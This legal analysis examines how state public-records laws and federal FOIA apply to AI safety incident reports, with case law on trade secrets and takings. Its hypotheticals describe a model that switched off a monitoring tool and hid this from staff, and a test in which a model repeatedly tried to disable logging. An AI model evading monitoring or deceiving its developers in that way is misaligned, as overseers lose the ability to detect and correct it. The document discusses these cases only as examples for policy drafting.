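The disputed passages covered safety as well as engineering. Waymo wanted to protect details of its emergency backup system and its processes for assessing and correcting the circumstances that led to collisions, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Sues the California DMV to Keep Driverless Crash Data Secret* (2022). An AI company's incident report would cover similar subjects.

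In *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), the Sacramento County Superior Court temporarily blocked the release on January 31 and granted a preliminary injunction on February 22. Judge Shelleyanne Chang found that Waymo was very likely to win because it had given detailed sworn statements about its trade secrets and there was no evidence that secrecy would conceal fraud or cause injustice. She also found that release would do Waymo great harm, while nobody had shown that a delay would hurt the requester.

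But the DMV filed a notice that it did not oppose the injunction, and the requester never appeared, which the Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) identified as an apparent key factor. The ruling is therefore weak evidence of how a court would treat safety records in a contested case. It was also preliminary, so a court could still have decided later that the passages were not trade secrets, as O'Hagan Meyer's *Superior Court Decision Provides Roadmap for Protecting Trade Secret Information* (2022) points out.

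The case gives a drafter reasons both for and against a categorical exemption. Under the ordinary rules, the requester got some information that such an exemption would have let the DMV withhold. But the company itself had to bring the lawsuit that protected its records, and a member of the public would have needed a lawyer to oppose it.

An AI developer relying only on SB 53's exemption could find it harder than Waymo did to stop a release. In *Marken v. Santa Monica-Malibu Unified School District* (2012), a California appeal court allowed suits to block the release of records that the law requires an agency to keep confidential. SB 53's exemption does not forbid release, so a developer would have to prove that the report contained trade secrets or find another law that prohibited disclosure. A legislature that wants companies to be able to sue to block a release should prohibit disclosure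 as well as write an exemption.

### California's findings rule

Since 2004, Article I, section 3(b) of California's constitution has required courts to read limits on public access narrowly and legislators to justify new limits with findings. The section, reproduced in Justia's *California Constitution*, preserves the constitutional right to privacy, which may help protect an employee's name or a victim's medical details.

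The narrow-reading rule matters most when a clause is ambiguous. In *Sierra Club v. Superior Court* (2013), Orange County refused to release a database of land parcels under the ordinary public-records rules, citing a provision that excluded computer software, including "computer mapping systems", from those rules. The California Supreme Court found that the phrase could refer to the software alone or to the data as well. It chose the narrower meaning because of section 3(b), and the county had to release the data. A court could similarly read the word "report" in SB 53 to cover the document a company filed but not a spreadsheet that Cal OES made from it.

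The California Legislature's findings on secrecy in SB 53 consist of one sentence, which cites only the dangers that disclosure poses to the public and to the response to an incident. These are reasonable grounds for withholding information about an unrepaired vulnerability. But the Legislature didn't explain why redaction would not be enough, or why a report should stay secret after the response is over.

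The sentence also omits other reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets, encouraging companies to write frankly, and hiding the identity of employees who report their employers. A court may still apply the exemption to a report that raises only those concerns, because the operative clause has no exception for harmless reports. But if that clause is unclear, the findings are one of the first places a judge will look for its purpose. A drafter in California should state each reason separately and explain why the ordinary exemptions would not protect that interest. New York and Illinois have no comparable constitutional rule on findings, though a statement of purpose would help their courts too.

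### Facts, emails and copies

An exemption for a report does not make every fact in the report secret. If Cal OES learns from a newspaper that a model has shut down a hospital's computers, it cannot use the developer's later report of the same event as a reason to withhold the article. It is less clear whether the exemption applies when the agency knows a fact only from the report and copies it into another record.

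New York's homeland security law uses broader wording. One provision, which LegalFix reproduces, exempts a security report and the material used to prepare it, and requires officials to protect "all information contained therein". If an AI law used that wording, an agency would not have to release a report's contents in another form. But the wording could also protect too much, because a company might add an embarrassing fact to its report and then argue that an agency could no longer release that fact from any source. The safer rule is to protect information that the agency obtained only from the filing.

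The largest gap in all three laws is their coverage of the agency's own emails and analyses. Suppose a Cal OES analyst writes a three-page memo that quotes two sentences from an incident report and concludes that the company's explanation is implausible. The memo isn't a report that anyone submitted to Cal OES, so SB 53's exemption does not clearly cover it.

California has a separate exemption for preliminary drafts, notes and agency memoranda. The California Legislature's *AB 1455* contains the exemption's opening words. The exemption applies only if the agency does not keep the material in the ordinary course of business and if the public interest clearly favours withholding it. The memo would probably fail the first condition if Cal OES kept it on file, and the agency would then have to rely on the catch-all exemption.

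New York's exemption for internal agency material is easier to use, but it does not cover factual tabulations, instructions to staff that affect the public, or final decisions. An agency could therefore withhold an official's opinion of a report but might have to release a table of incident dates.

Illinois exempts an audit's "derivative documents" from disclosure, but only if a third party prepared them. The state's Freedom of Information Act exempts records that an organ-transplant board or its staff prepared about applications the board received. Legislators could have used that wording for AI reports, but they might have had good reason not to, because staff analyses are also the best evidence of whether the agency did its job. Exempting only the passages that reveal a company's information would let the public see the rest of those analyses.

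New York's law allows its office to send incident "reports" and risk "summaries" to other governmental entities, but expressly exempts only a "report" sent this way. Because of this wording and the mistaken reference to section 1421, a requester could argue that neither clause covers a summary sent to another agency.

In California, a copy held by another state agency is probably still exempt, because it remains a report that a company submitted to Cal OES. The Legislature's copy is less clearly exempt. SB 53 exempts the reports from the California Public Records Act, but a request for the Legislature's copy would fall under a separate statute with its own exemptions. Lawmakers are among the most likely recipients. CalMatters (2025) reported that officials would share the reports with lawmakers and the governor, though SB 53 permits but does not require this.

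The governor's office can use a separate exemption for correspondence. State officials relied on it to refuse a records request that covered groups in a publicity campaign sponsored by utility companies, according to Rulings.law's *Tentative Ruling* (2023). The exemption might also protect a letter about an AI incident. State exemptions don't bind federal agencies, so federal law applies to any copy sent to one.

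### Waiver, expiry and lawsuits

In California, an agency that releases an exempt record to one member of the public waives the exemption. This rule applies to the Public Records Act's main exemptions and to "similar provisions", which probably include SB 53's. It does not apply when an agency produces a record in a lawsuit or because another law requires it to.

In *Ardon v. City of Los Angeles* (2016), the California Supreme Court held that the city did not waive its privileges by accidentally giving a requester documents that included confidential legal advice. SB 53 has no waiver provision, so Cal OES would have to rely on this reasoning if an employee released a filing by mistake. A drafter could remove the doubt by providing that a mistaken or unauthorised release does not end the exemption.

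If a company publishes its own account of an incident, its confidential report does not automatically become public, because the exemption belongs to the agency. But a fact the company has published is no longer a trade secret, and an agency that has to balance public interests would find it hard to justify withholding it.

None of the three exemptions expires. A summary filed in 2027 about a model that the company retires in 2029 would still be exempt in 2057. Legislatures have set time limits on exemptions for other records. The Illinois exemption for license-plate camera data ends on July 1, 2028, and another for defense budgets in death-penalty cases lasted only until the trial ended. AB 748 lets California police withhold a recording of a shooting for 45 days if its release would substantially interfere with an investigation, and requires more justification for longer delays.

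A similar rule would suit incident reports. New York's office could achieve part of this without changing the exemption, because its rulemaking powers let it consider requiring companies to publish information after a critical safety incident. The public could then get an account of the event while the original report stayed secret.

Litigants could obtain the filings much sooner. To refuse them, Cal OES would probably rely most on section 1040 of the Evidence Code, which protects information that a public employee acquired in confidence. The privilege is absolute if a state or federal statute forbids disclosure. Otherwise, a judge weighs the need for confidentiality against the need for the evidence. SB 53 does not forbid disclosure of incident reports, so the balancing test would probably apply. Cal OES could then cite its web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, where it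 promises that developers and members of the public can submit reports "confidentially".

A plaintiff can also demand the report directly from the company, along with the underlying assessments and messages. The company could claim trade secrecy, but judges often respond by ordering the other side to keep the documents confidential. If a party later attaches the report to a court filing, the public can usually read it unless the judge seals it.

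These rules may soon matter in a California lawsuit. In November 2026 the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). If either side seeks filings that OpenAI made under SB 53, the public-records exemption will not justify withholding them.

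A legislature could go further and bar litigants from using the filings as evidence. Federal law does this for the National Transportation Safety Board's own accident reports in damages suits, although litigants can still use investigators' factual findings. Such a rule might lead companies to write more candidly, but an injured person would lose possible evidence of what the company knew. A drafter who adopts it should therefore leave the underlying facts and company records open to discovery.

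### A model clause

A clause that dealt with most of these gaps could read:

> (a) A report or summary that any person submits under this Act is exempt from the public-records law when held by any public body in this state, whether or not a reported event proves to be a critical safety incident.
>
> (b) The exemption covers any part of another record that would reveal information a public body obtained only from a report or summary. It does not cover information that the body obtained elsewhere.
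>
> (c) A public body does not waive the exemption by releasing a record by mistake, or by sharing it with another public body that agrees in writing to keep it confidential.
>
> (d) The exemption ends three years after filing, except for passages whose release the agency finds, in writing, would still endanger public safety or security, disclose a trade secret or identify an employee.

The three-year limit is a judgment call, and a legislature might prefer a shorter one for incident reports. In California, the clause would need supporting findings and would have to name both the Public Records Act and the statute on legislative records. Paragraph (b) deliberately leaves an analyst's opinions to the ordinary exemptions.

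### A reporter asks for everything

Suppose a large California developer told Cal OES that on March 3 an internal model switched off a monitoring tool and hid this from staff. A reporter hears a rumour and asks Cal OES for all its records on the event, naming the company and the date. LCW's *AB 370* (2025) explains that the agency must give its reasons with its decision on the request.

Cal OES finds five kinds of record. The table gives its likely answers under SB 53 as it stands.

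| Record | Likely answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The company's incident report and a later amendment | Withhold | SB 53 exempts both. The reporter's best argument would be that the event was not a critical safety incident |
| The next internal-use risk summary, which discusses the event | Withhold | SB 53 exempts the whole summary, including passages on other subjects |
| An analyst's memo and staff emails about the report | Uncertain | SB 53 does not clearly cover them. Cal OES would probably have to justify each refusal and release harmless passages |
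| A letter to the governor's office with the report attached | Withhold the report; the letter is uncertain | The attachment is still a report submitted to Cal OES. The letter may qualify as correspondence with the governor |
| The company's public statement and an invoice from a consultant who studied the event | Release, perhaps with redactions to the invoice | The statement is already public, and the invoice records how the agency spent public money |

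If the reporter sues, most of the case will probably be about the memo and emails. The judge can read them privately and decide which passages Cal OES must release. An unclear exemption can take up the state's time and also cost it money, because a requester who wins can recover legal fees from the agency.

If Cal OES withholds all the filings, it doesn't have to give the reporter a list of them, but it does have to give a reason for refusing. If it cites the exemption for critical safety incident reports, she can infer that the company filed one. SB 53 doesn't make the existence of a report secret or provide a procedure for refusing to confirm or deny it. A drafter should specify whether the existence of a report is confidential. Confirming that a company has filed a report rarely helps an attacker, and it lets the public ask the company what happened.

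## What happens to copies held by federal agencies

SB 53's exemption applies only to the California Public Records Act, which does not bind federal agencies. A federal agency that receives a copy of a report from Cal OES must release it on request unless one of FOIA's nine exemptions covers it. For example, if Cal OES refuses a reporter's request for a report about a model that switched off a monitoring tool, and then sends a copy to a federal agency, the reporter can ask that agency for the same document.

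SB 53 sets few conditions on such a transfer. Cal OES or the Attorney General may send incident reports and covered employees' reports to the federal government, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the text. They must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but they do not have to tell the developer or get a promise of secrecy from the receiving agency. The statute gives them no express power to send internal-use risk summaries.

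New York's office can also send summaries and, according to IRMI, may consider the same risks but does not have to. New York's exemption for transmitted reports applies only to the state's own public-records law.

### The elements of Exemption 4

A federal agency would probably rely on FOIA's Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that the agency got from a person and that is privileged or confidential. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many FOIA cases, defines a trade secret narrowly, as a valuable secret plan, formula, process or device for making a product. An account of an accident rarely fits that definition, so the agency usually has to show that the information is commercial, came from a person, and is confidential.

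"Commercial" has its ordinary meaning. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit considered a request for the names of companies that had supplied the government with a lethal-injection drug. It held that the information itself must be commercial in nature or function, and that commercial consequences from its release are not enough. A description of how a company's product behaved would probably pass this test, but a passage about an injured employee might not.

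A "person" can be a company or a state government, so an incident report from either the developer or Cal OES qualifies. A federal agency does not count as a person, so it cannot use Exemption 4 for information it created itself. In 2010 the federal appeals court in New York ordered the Federal Reserve to release details of its emergency loans to banks because the Federal Reserve had generated those details itself by making the loans. An agency can still withhold any part of its own analysis that repeats information a company supplied.

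### How the meaning of "confidential" changed

FOIA does not define "confidential". For 45 years the leading definition came from *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), in which a conservation group sought the financial records of businesses operating in national parks. The D.C. Circuit held that information was confidential only if its release would probably either make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in future or cause substantial harm to the supplier's competitive position.

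This test made compulsory safety reports hard to withhold. Companies must keep filing them even if earlier ones become public, and disclosure can embarrass a company without helping its rivals.

The D.C. Circuit relaxed the test for voluntary reports in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). After the Three Mile Island accident, utilities set up an institute that wrote candid reports on safety problems at nuclear plants. The institute gave the reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the agency not publish them. The court held that information a company gives voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. It kept the older test for information the government requires companies to submit.

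The group requesting the reports objected that regulators and companies could now avoid scrutiny by agreeing to keep reporting voluntary. The court replied that FOIA does not require agencies to use their powers in the way that makes the most information public. This created a problem for anyone designing a reporting scheme, because making a report mandatory also made it easier for outsiders to obtain.

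The Supreme Court ended the distinction in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), in an opinion by Justice Neil Gorsuch. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store received in food-stamp payments. The department's witnesses testified that rivals could use the figures to choose sites for new stores. The trial judge accepted that release could do some competitive harm but was not convinced the harm would be substantial. The judge therefore ordered disclosure, as the old test required.

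The Supreme Court reversed 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The Court found that Exemption 4's text does not mention competitive harm. "Confidential" meant "private" or "secret" when Congress passed FOIA in 1966, and the Court applied that meaning to both voluntary and compulsory filings.

Under this meaning, Gorsuch wrote, the owner must customarily keep the information private, and the government may also have to give some assurance that it will do the same. The Court treated the first condition as essential. It did not decide whether the second is too, because the department had long promised retailers that it would protect their figures. A developer whose report reaches a federal agency without such a promise is therefore in a weaker position than those retailers.

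### The foreseeable-harm rule

Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented in part, would have required an agency to show that release would cause the owner genuine economic harm. Congress had already added a similar requirement to FOIA in 2016, but the newspaper had filed its request before then. Under the 2016 rule, an agency may withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if the law prohibits release. The rule covers every exemption except Exemption 3, according to *Jigsaw Productions v. SEC* (2026).

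Courts disagree about which interest Exemption 4 protects. If it protects secrecy itself, any release causes harm and the 2016 rule adds no further requirement. Several courts have instead required genuine harm to the company's economic or business interests, which revives part of the test the Supreme Court rejected. This question was central to the dispute over Tesla's crash data.

### Tesla's crash data

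Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot. The agency publishes the data but redacts some of it at the companies' request. The Washington Post sued under FOIA for the redacted information. Tesla argued that competitors could use it to "assess the efficacy" of the company's hardware and software, according to The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla cries competitive harm over self-driving crash data disclosure*.

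A federal judge in Washington ruled on March 25, 2026, and neither side won completely. The table is based on FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) and Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

| Information | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's hardware and software versions, and its written accounts of crashes | NHTSA may withhold it | Tesla kept the information private, and release would cause competitive harm |
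| The conditions in which Tesla's system is designed to operate | NHTSA has not yet justified withholding it | The parties still dispute whether release would cause foreseeable harm |
| Information from other manufacturers | NHTSA has not justified withholding it | The companies' requests for secrecy, and NHTSA's decisions to grant them, do not prove that they kept the information private |
| Exact crash locations | Undecided | The judge needed to know more about the privacy interests, which seemed slight |

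Tesla did better than the other manufacturers largely because it took part in the case and supplied its own evidence, which filled gaps in NHTSA's. In a different case decided the same day, the National Cancer Institute had withheld records about a medical journal, but its witness could not explain how he or she knew the journal's privacy practices. FOIA Advisor reports that the judge gave the institute another chance to prove its case. An agency that receives an AI incident report from Cal OES would have the same difficulty, since its officials may never have spoken to the developer.

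The judge in the Tesla case also held that a company's own practice matters, not its industry's. If one AI developer publishes detailed accounts of its incidents and another never does, an agency might have to release a report by the first and withhold a very similar report by the second. The ruling gives companies a reason to be consistently secretive.

The judge agreed with other courts in Washington that a government assurance of confidentiality is at least relevant to the question *Argus Leader* left open. NHTSA had granted Tesla's requests for confidential treatment so routinely that the company could reasonably rely on the practice. A new AI agency has no such record, so a written promise would help developers.

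Redactions continued after the ruling. In October 2026, Tesla's data on a fatal crash in New Jersey still contained redactions, though it confirmed that driver assistance was engaged, according to Lambert's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (2026).

### Three AI safety documents under Exemption 4

The incident report about the monitoring tool would probably count as commercial because it describes how a company's product and controls performed. The developer could show that it kept the event private if only a few employees knew about it and it published nothing. It could cite SB 53's exemption as an assurance of confidentiality, but that assurance came from California, and a court might give it little weight when the federal agency promised nothing.

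The agency would find it harder to prove harm, because Exemption 4 protects the company's business, not the public's safety. Before engineers repair the flaw, the best reason for secrecy is that an attacker could exploit it, which is also the reason the California Legislature gave for its exemption. The agency would have to argue that an attack would damage the company commercially, or use a different exemption, such as the one for classified information. After the repair, the company could still object that the report shows rivals how its monitoring works. Embarrassment alone would probably not be enough to prove harm.

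If the forwarded document is an employee's report, the agency can use FOIA's privacy exemption to withhold the employee's name. That exemption usually requires the agency to weigh privacy against the public interest in disclosure, so it gives the employee less certainty than SB 53 does.

FOIA requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. This rule would apply to a risk assessment that a company has partly published. In the hypothetical test described earlier, the company stated publicly that its controls caught most of a model's attempts to avoid monitoring, while its confidential summary gave the figure as 11 out of 12. The agency would have to release the published statement but could try to withhold the exact figure.

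The Tesla ruling offers some support for this, because the judge held that Tesla had not made its compiled data public by letting drivers see individual pieces of data about their own cars on a phone or touchscreen. A requester could still argue that an exact count does no extra harm once the company has admitted that its controls sometimes failed. The requester would have a stronger argument if the company had published exact counts for its earlier models, because the company could then hardly claim that it customarily kept such counts private.

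Test results that a company shares under a voluntary agreement are the easiest of the three to protect. In May 2026 the government announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it evaluate their new models before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). An executive order in June encouraged more such cooperation. Morgan Lewis' *Executive order promotes public-private cooperation on AI innovation and security* (2026) advises developers to examine the confidentiality terms, the permitted uses of their information and how long the government will have access before taking part.

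If the agreement promises secrecy, the company's results satisfy even the stricter reading of *Argus Leader*. The agency can also show foreseeable harm more easily, because companies can stop sharing their results if they see them published. But the promise does not override FOIA. If the company announces a result at a product launch, the agency cannot use the contract's confidentiality label to withhold that result.

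Results from tests that the agency runs itself are less protected from disclosure. The agency created them, so Exemption 4 covers only the parts that reveal what the company supplied, such as details of an unreleased model. FOIA separately protects some drafts and internal advice, but a final table of scores might not qualify. The same reasoning applies to the government's testing methods. In August 2026 the White House declined to publish a model-evaluation framework that it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Critics said the secrecy might give some companies a head start. If federal officials wrote the framework, they would need an exemption other than Exemption 4 to withhold it.

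### A federal statute that bars release

Congress could remove most of this uncertainty through Exemption 3, which covers records that another federal statute specifically exempts from disclosure. That statute must leave the agency no discretion to release the records, set particular criteria for withholding them, or identify particular types of material to withhold. A statute enacted after October 28, 2009, must also cite Exemption 3 by its section number. SB 53 cannot qualify because it is a state law.

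An agency using Exemption 3 has to show only that the statute it cites qualifies and covers the record. It does not have to predict any harm, and it may not have to look for harmless passages to release. A federal judge repeated the latter view in April 2026 in a case about proposed export restrictions, according to FOIA Advisor. The Justice Department keeps a table of the statutes that courts have accepted, including one that protects certain training materials on labor relations.

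The wording of an Exemption 3 statute has to be exact. In 2000 Congress limited the release of early-warning data that carmakers and tire makers send to NHTSA. A tire industry group argued that the limit was an Exemption 3 statute, but the D.C. Circuit disagreed in 2008 because the limit referred to a different disclosure provision rather than FOIA. Automotive Fleet's *Appeals Court Rules Government Can't Withhold Car Accident Data from Public* (2008) reported that the ruling could open the data to journalists and consumer groups.

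The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is a better model. It provides for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, to report serious cyber incidents to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 72 hours. Congress protected the reports in several ways:

- It exempted them from FOIA, with the required citation to Exemption 3, and from state and local public-records laws.
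- It provided that a company does not give up trade-secret protection or any legal privilege by filing a report.
- It generally barred federal, state and local regulators from using information they obtained solely from a report to take action against the company that filed it.
- It kept the reports, and drafts written only to prepare them, out of evidence and discovery. Litigants can still seek the underlying records.

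A federal AI law with the same terms would protect a report held at any level of government, because Congress can override state public-records laws as well as amend FOIA, which states cannot override. But the limit on regulators would be a large concession. If a developer reported that it had ignored its own safety framework, an enforcer would need evidence from another source. A drafter can adopt CIRCIA's secrecy provisions without that limit.

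CIRCIA would probably not protect an incident report that Cal OES forwards to CISA, since the developer did not file it under the federal law. If the incident was a cyberattack, the developer could file its own report with CISA. CIRCIA protects voluntary reports as well as required ones.

### How a company can stop a release

An executive order issued by President Ronald Reagan in 1987 usually requires federal agencies to notify a company before releasing its commercial information, give it time to object, and explain in writing if they reject its objections. They must also notify the company again before the planned release so that it has time to sue.

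Companies prepare for possible disclosure when they file. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), a letter dated March 9, Tesla asked NHTSA to protect every marked page of a submission about eight incidents. It cited both Exemption 4 and NHTSA's own rules on confidential business information.

An AI developer might never receive the warning if a state passed its report to the federal agency. The 1987 order treats whoever supplied the information as the submitter, and expressly includes state governments. The federal agency could therefore notify only Cal OES, which has no duty under SB 53 to tell the developer. A state could prevent this with a law requiring its own agency to notify the developer before sending a report, attach the developer's claim of confidentiality, and ask the federal agency to send any later notice to both the state agency and the developer. In an emergency,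 the state agency could send the report first and notify the developer within a day or two.

The company's right to sue comes from *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). Chrysler tried to stop a defense agency from releasing reports on the company's employment of women and minorities. The Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to, so a company cannot sue under FOIA to keep its records secret. But it can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that break the law.

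The Trade Secrets Act is the law most likely to help the company. It makes it a crime for a federal official to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, and the penalties include dismissal and up to a year in prison. A company cannot sue under the Act, but it can argue that a release is unlawful because it would violate the Act. The D.C. Circuit has held that the Act covers at least everything in Exemption 4, so an agency that finds that Exemption 4 applies usually cannot release the information unless another law authorizes it.

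A federal official who leaks a confidential filing risks prosecution, a protection that SB 53 does not give developers. But this protection applies only if the information is confidential. If an agency reasonably decides that a report is not confidential, a judge will usually review that decision on the evidence the agency had at the time, so a company that sends a one-page objection may not get a chance to strengthen it in court.

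A company can also join a lawsuit that a requester has already brought. In the food-stamp case, the Department of Agriculture lost at trial and decided not to appeal, but it alerted the retailers. Their trade association took over the case and won in the Supreme Court.

### Federal standards in place of state reports

More incident reports could go directly to federal agencies if states use their power to accept a federal standard in place of their own reporting rules. In California and New York, the standard can be a law, regulation or guidance document. It must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its requirements for reporting critical safety incidents must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The state agency must withdraw its approval if the standard no longer qualifies.

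A developer that chooses this route declares its intention to the state agency. If it then fails to follow the federal standard, it violates state law. Federal guidance, which is normally not binding, could therefore become enforceable against a company that opts into it. Large developers must still file internal-use risk summaries with the state, even if they choose this route.

Neither state requires the federal standard to keep reports confidential. In California, where the developer may no longer have to send the state anything, FOIA could be the only public-records law that applies to the report. In New York, the developer must send the state a copy, so a requester could request the same document from both governments. A drafter can address this by accepting a federal standard only if an Exemption 3 statute protects the reports.

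It is unclear whether any state has designated a federal standard, and there are few candidates. CIRCIA covers cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, so it would not apply to a model that deceived its developer without a cyberattack.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is also a poor candidate. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent external auditor, and have a board committee oversee the work. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes a two-page voluntary document and mentions no duty to send incident reports or audits to the government, and no terms for keeping such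 material confidential.

In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Under the accord, the auditors report to the board committee, so their findings can stay inside the company, where FOIA does not apply. If a company gave the government a copy, ordinary FOIA rules would apply to that copy. The company would need a separate promise of confidentiality to be in the same position as the retailers in *Argus Leader*.

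More than one agency could also end up with a copy. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force that negotiated the deadlines, and the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy attended its meeting with the companies. Each agency that kept a copy would have to answer the FOIA requests it received, and two agencies could decide differently whether to release the same audit.

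FOIA does not cover the president's immediate staff or White House offices whose only function is to advise and assist the president. The public generally cannot request their records until five years after the president leaves office, and the president can restrict confidential commercial information for up to 12 years. Officials at the Commerce Department's AI center, CAISI, have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If that office only advises and assists the president, a requester could not use FOIA to obtain its copy of a company's test results, but could still ask the Commerce Department for any copy that CAISI had kept.

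## Meeting the trade-secret objection

The trade-secret objection to an AI safety law is an argument about property, and it has four steps:

1. A trade secret is property.
2. Publication destroys it, because rivals can then use the information.
3. If the owner reasonably expected the information to stay secret, a law that forces publication takes the owner's property.
4. The government must pay for property it takes.

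Confidential filing defeats the second step of the argument, because the company's rivals don't learn the secret when an official reads the filing, so it keeps its value. This works only while the agency keeps the filing secret. If a later legislature wants to publish old filings, the earlier promise of secrecy strengthens the third step.

### Monsanto's pesticide data

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto, a chemical company, had to give test data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides for sale. It had spent more than $23.6 million producing data on health, safety and the environment. In 1978 Congress let the EPA publish most such data, even if they contained trade secrets, and use one company's data to assess a rival's application. Monsanto sued, and a trial judge blocked both practices.

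The Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets that state law treats as property. An owner can sell a trade secret or place it in a trust, as with other property. But an owner who reveals it to people with no duty to keep it confidential loses the property right.

The Court then asked whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the EPA would keep its data secret. Congress had changed the law twice, so the answer depended on when Monsanto submitted the data.

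| Date of submission | The law at that time | Would publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | The pesticide statute had no rule on publishing safety data | No, because nobody had promised Monsanto secrecy |
| October 22, 1972, to September 30, 1978 | Companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the EPA could not publish data that it agreed were trade secrets | Yes, if Monsanto had marked the data, they were trade secrets under state law, and it received no adequate compensation |
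| After September 30, 1978 | The EPA could publish most safety data | No, because Monsanto knew the terms when it submitted the data |

For its earliest data, Monsanto could cite the Trade Secrets Act, but the Court said that the Act punishes officials for unauthorised disclosure and gives no guarantee to companies that submit data. The Court added that Monsanto should have foreseen that the government might favour disclosure, because pesticides had long caused public concern. From 1972 to 1978, however, Congress expressly guaranteed confidentiality, and Monsanto submitted data on that understanding.

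Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about the earliest data. She argued that a criminal statute gave Monsanto at least as much reason to expect secrecy as the 1972 provision, which punished officials only if they intended to defraud. No other justice joined her, so a company has a weak claim if it relies on general trade-secret law and the statute under which it files contains no promise of secrecy.

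The Court treated Monsanto's submission of its latest data as a voluntary exchange for permission to sell pesticides. Such an exchange is not a taking if the company knows the conditions and they are rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

The Supreme Court also lifted the injunction Monsanto had won against the law. An owner generally cannot stop a lawful taking for public use if it can sue for compensation afterward, and a federal statute allowed Monsanto to sue the United States. That statute does not cover claims against a state, so a state that wants the same protection from injunctions should make sure companies can claim compensation in its own courts.

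The Court also said in a footnote that a company has a takings claim only for the loss of an advantage over competitors, not for profits that fall because published data reveal a product's harmful side effects. In the hypothetical assessment described earlier, a monitoring system missed one of a model's 12 attempts to switch off a logging tool. The state would owe the developer nothing if customers left after reading that figure, but it might have to pay if a rival copied the monitoring system from a published description.

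The Court also held that the EPA could take a trade secret without publishing it if it used Monsanto's data to approve a competitor's product. An agency that passed one developer's monitoring design to other developers as an example of good practice could face a similar claim. A confidentiality rule should therefore cover how the agency uses a filing as well as who can read it.

### Cigarette ingredients in Massachusetts

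Massachusetts tried to combine confidential filing with a power to publish later. A 1996 law made tobacco companies file ingredient lists with the state's health department. The lists had to give each brand's added ingredients by relative amount, according to the First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly*. *Takings, trade secrets, and tobacco* explains that the lists would become public records if the department found a "reasonable scientific basis" to think that disclosure "could reduce risks to public health". The state's attorney general also had to advise that publication would not be an unconstitutional taking.

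The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for part of New England and Puerto Rico, ruled for the tobacco companies in 2002. Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002) summarises the reasons. Protecting public health might be a compelling purpose, but the Massachusetts law was poorly tailored to it, and its benefits were speculative, while the companies stood to lose very valuable secrets. Massachusetts also gave the companies nothing substantial in return, and it could not make them surrender their trade secrets as a condition of selling a legal product.

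This is hard to reconcile with the *Monsanto* ruling on data submitted after 1978, because Massachusetts had also warned companies that it might publish what they filed. The cases differ, though, in that cigarette makers had developed and guarded many of their recipes long before the state's law existed. Pesticide makers, unlike cigarette makers, also received something in exchange for their data: a government registration and a ten-year period during which the EPA would not use data on new active ingredients to help a competitor.

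The Supreme Court later narrowed the idea of an exchange. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a federal program that required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop. The government argued that growers had accepted this condition by choosing to sell raisins. The Court answered that selling raisins is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property, and it distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products.

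If California began to publish the safety filings, a developer could claim that the state had taken its trade secrets without compensation. California would compare frontier models to pesticides and cite *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which held that disclosing a pesticide maker's data was not a taking if the company had submitted it, knowing the terms, to get permission to sell its product. The developer would cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which held that selling raisins is not a special government benefit that the state can grant in exchange for property. The developer could add that SB 53 gives it no licence or period of exclusive use in return for its filings. No court has to settle the question while Cal OES keeps the filings secret.

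### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI's lawsuit against California's Attorney General, *xAI v. Bonta*, applies the takings argument to a law that requires publication from the start. The training-data summary that AB 2013 makes developers publish must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, how many data points there are and how the developer cleaned them. The law reaches back to models released since 2022. It also has no exception for trade secrets, as Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out.

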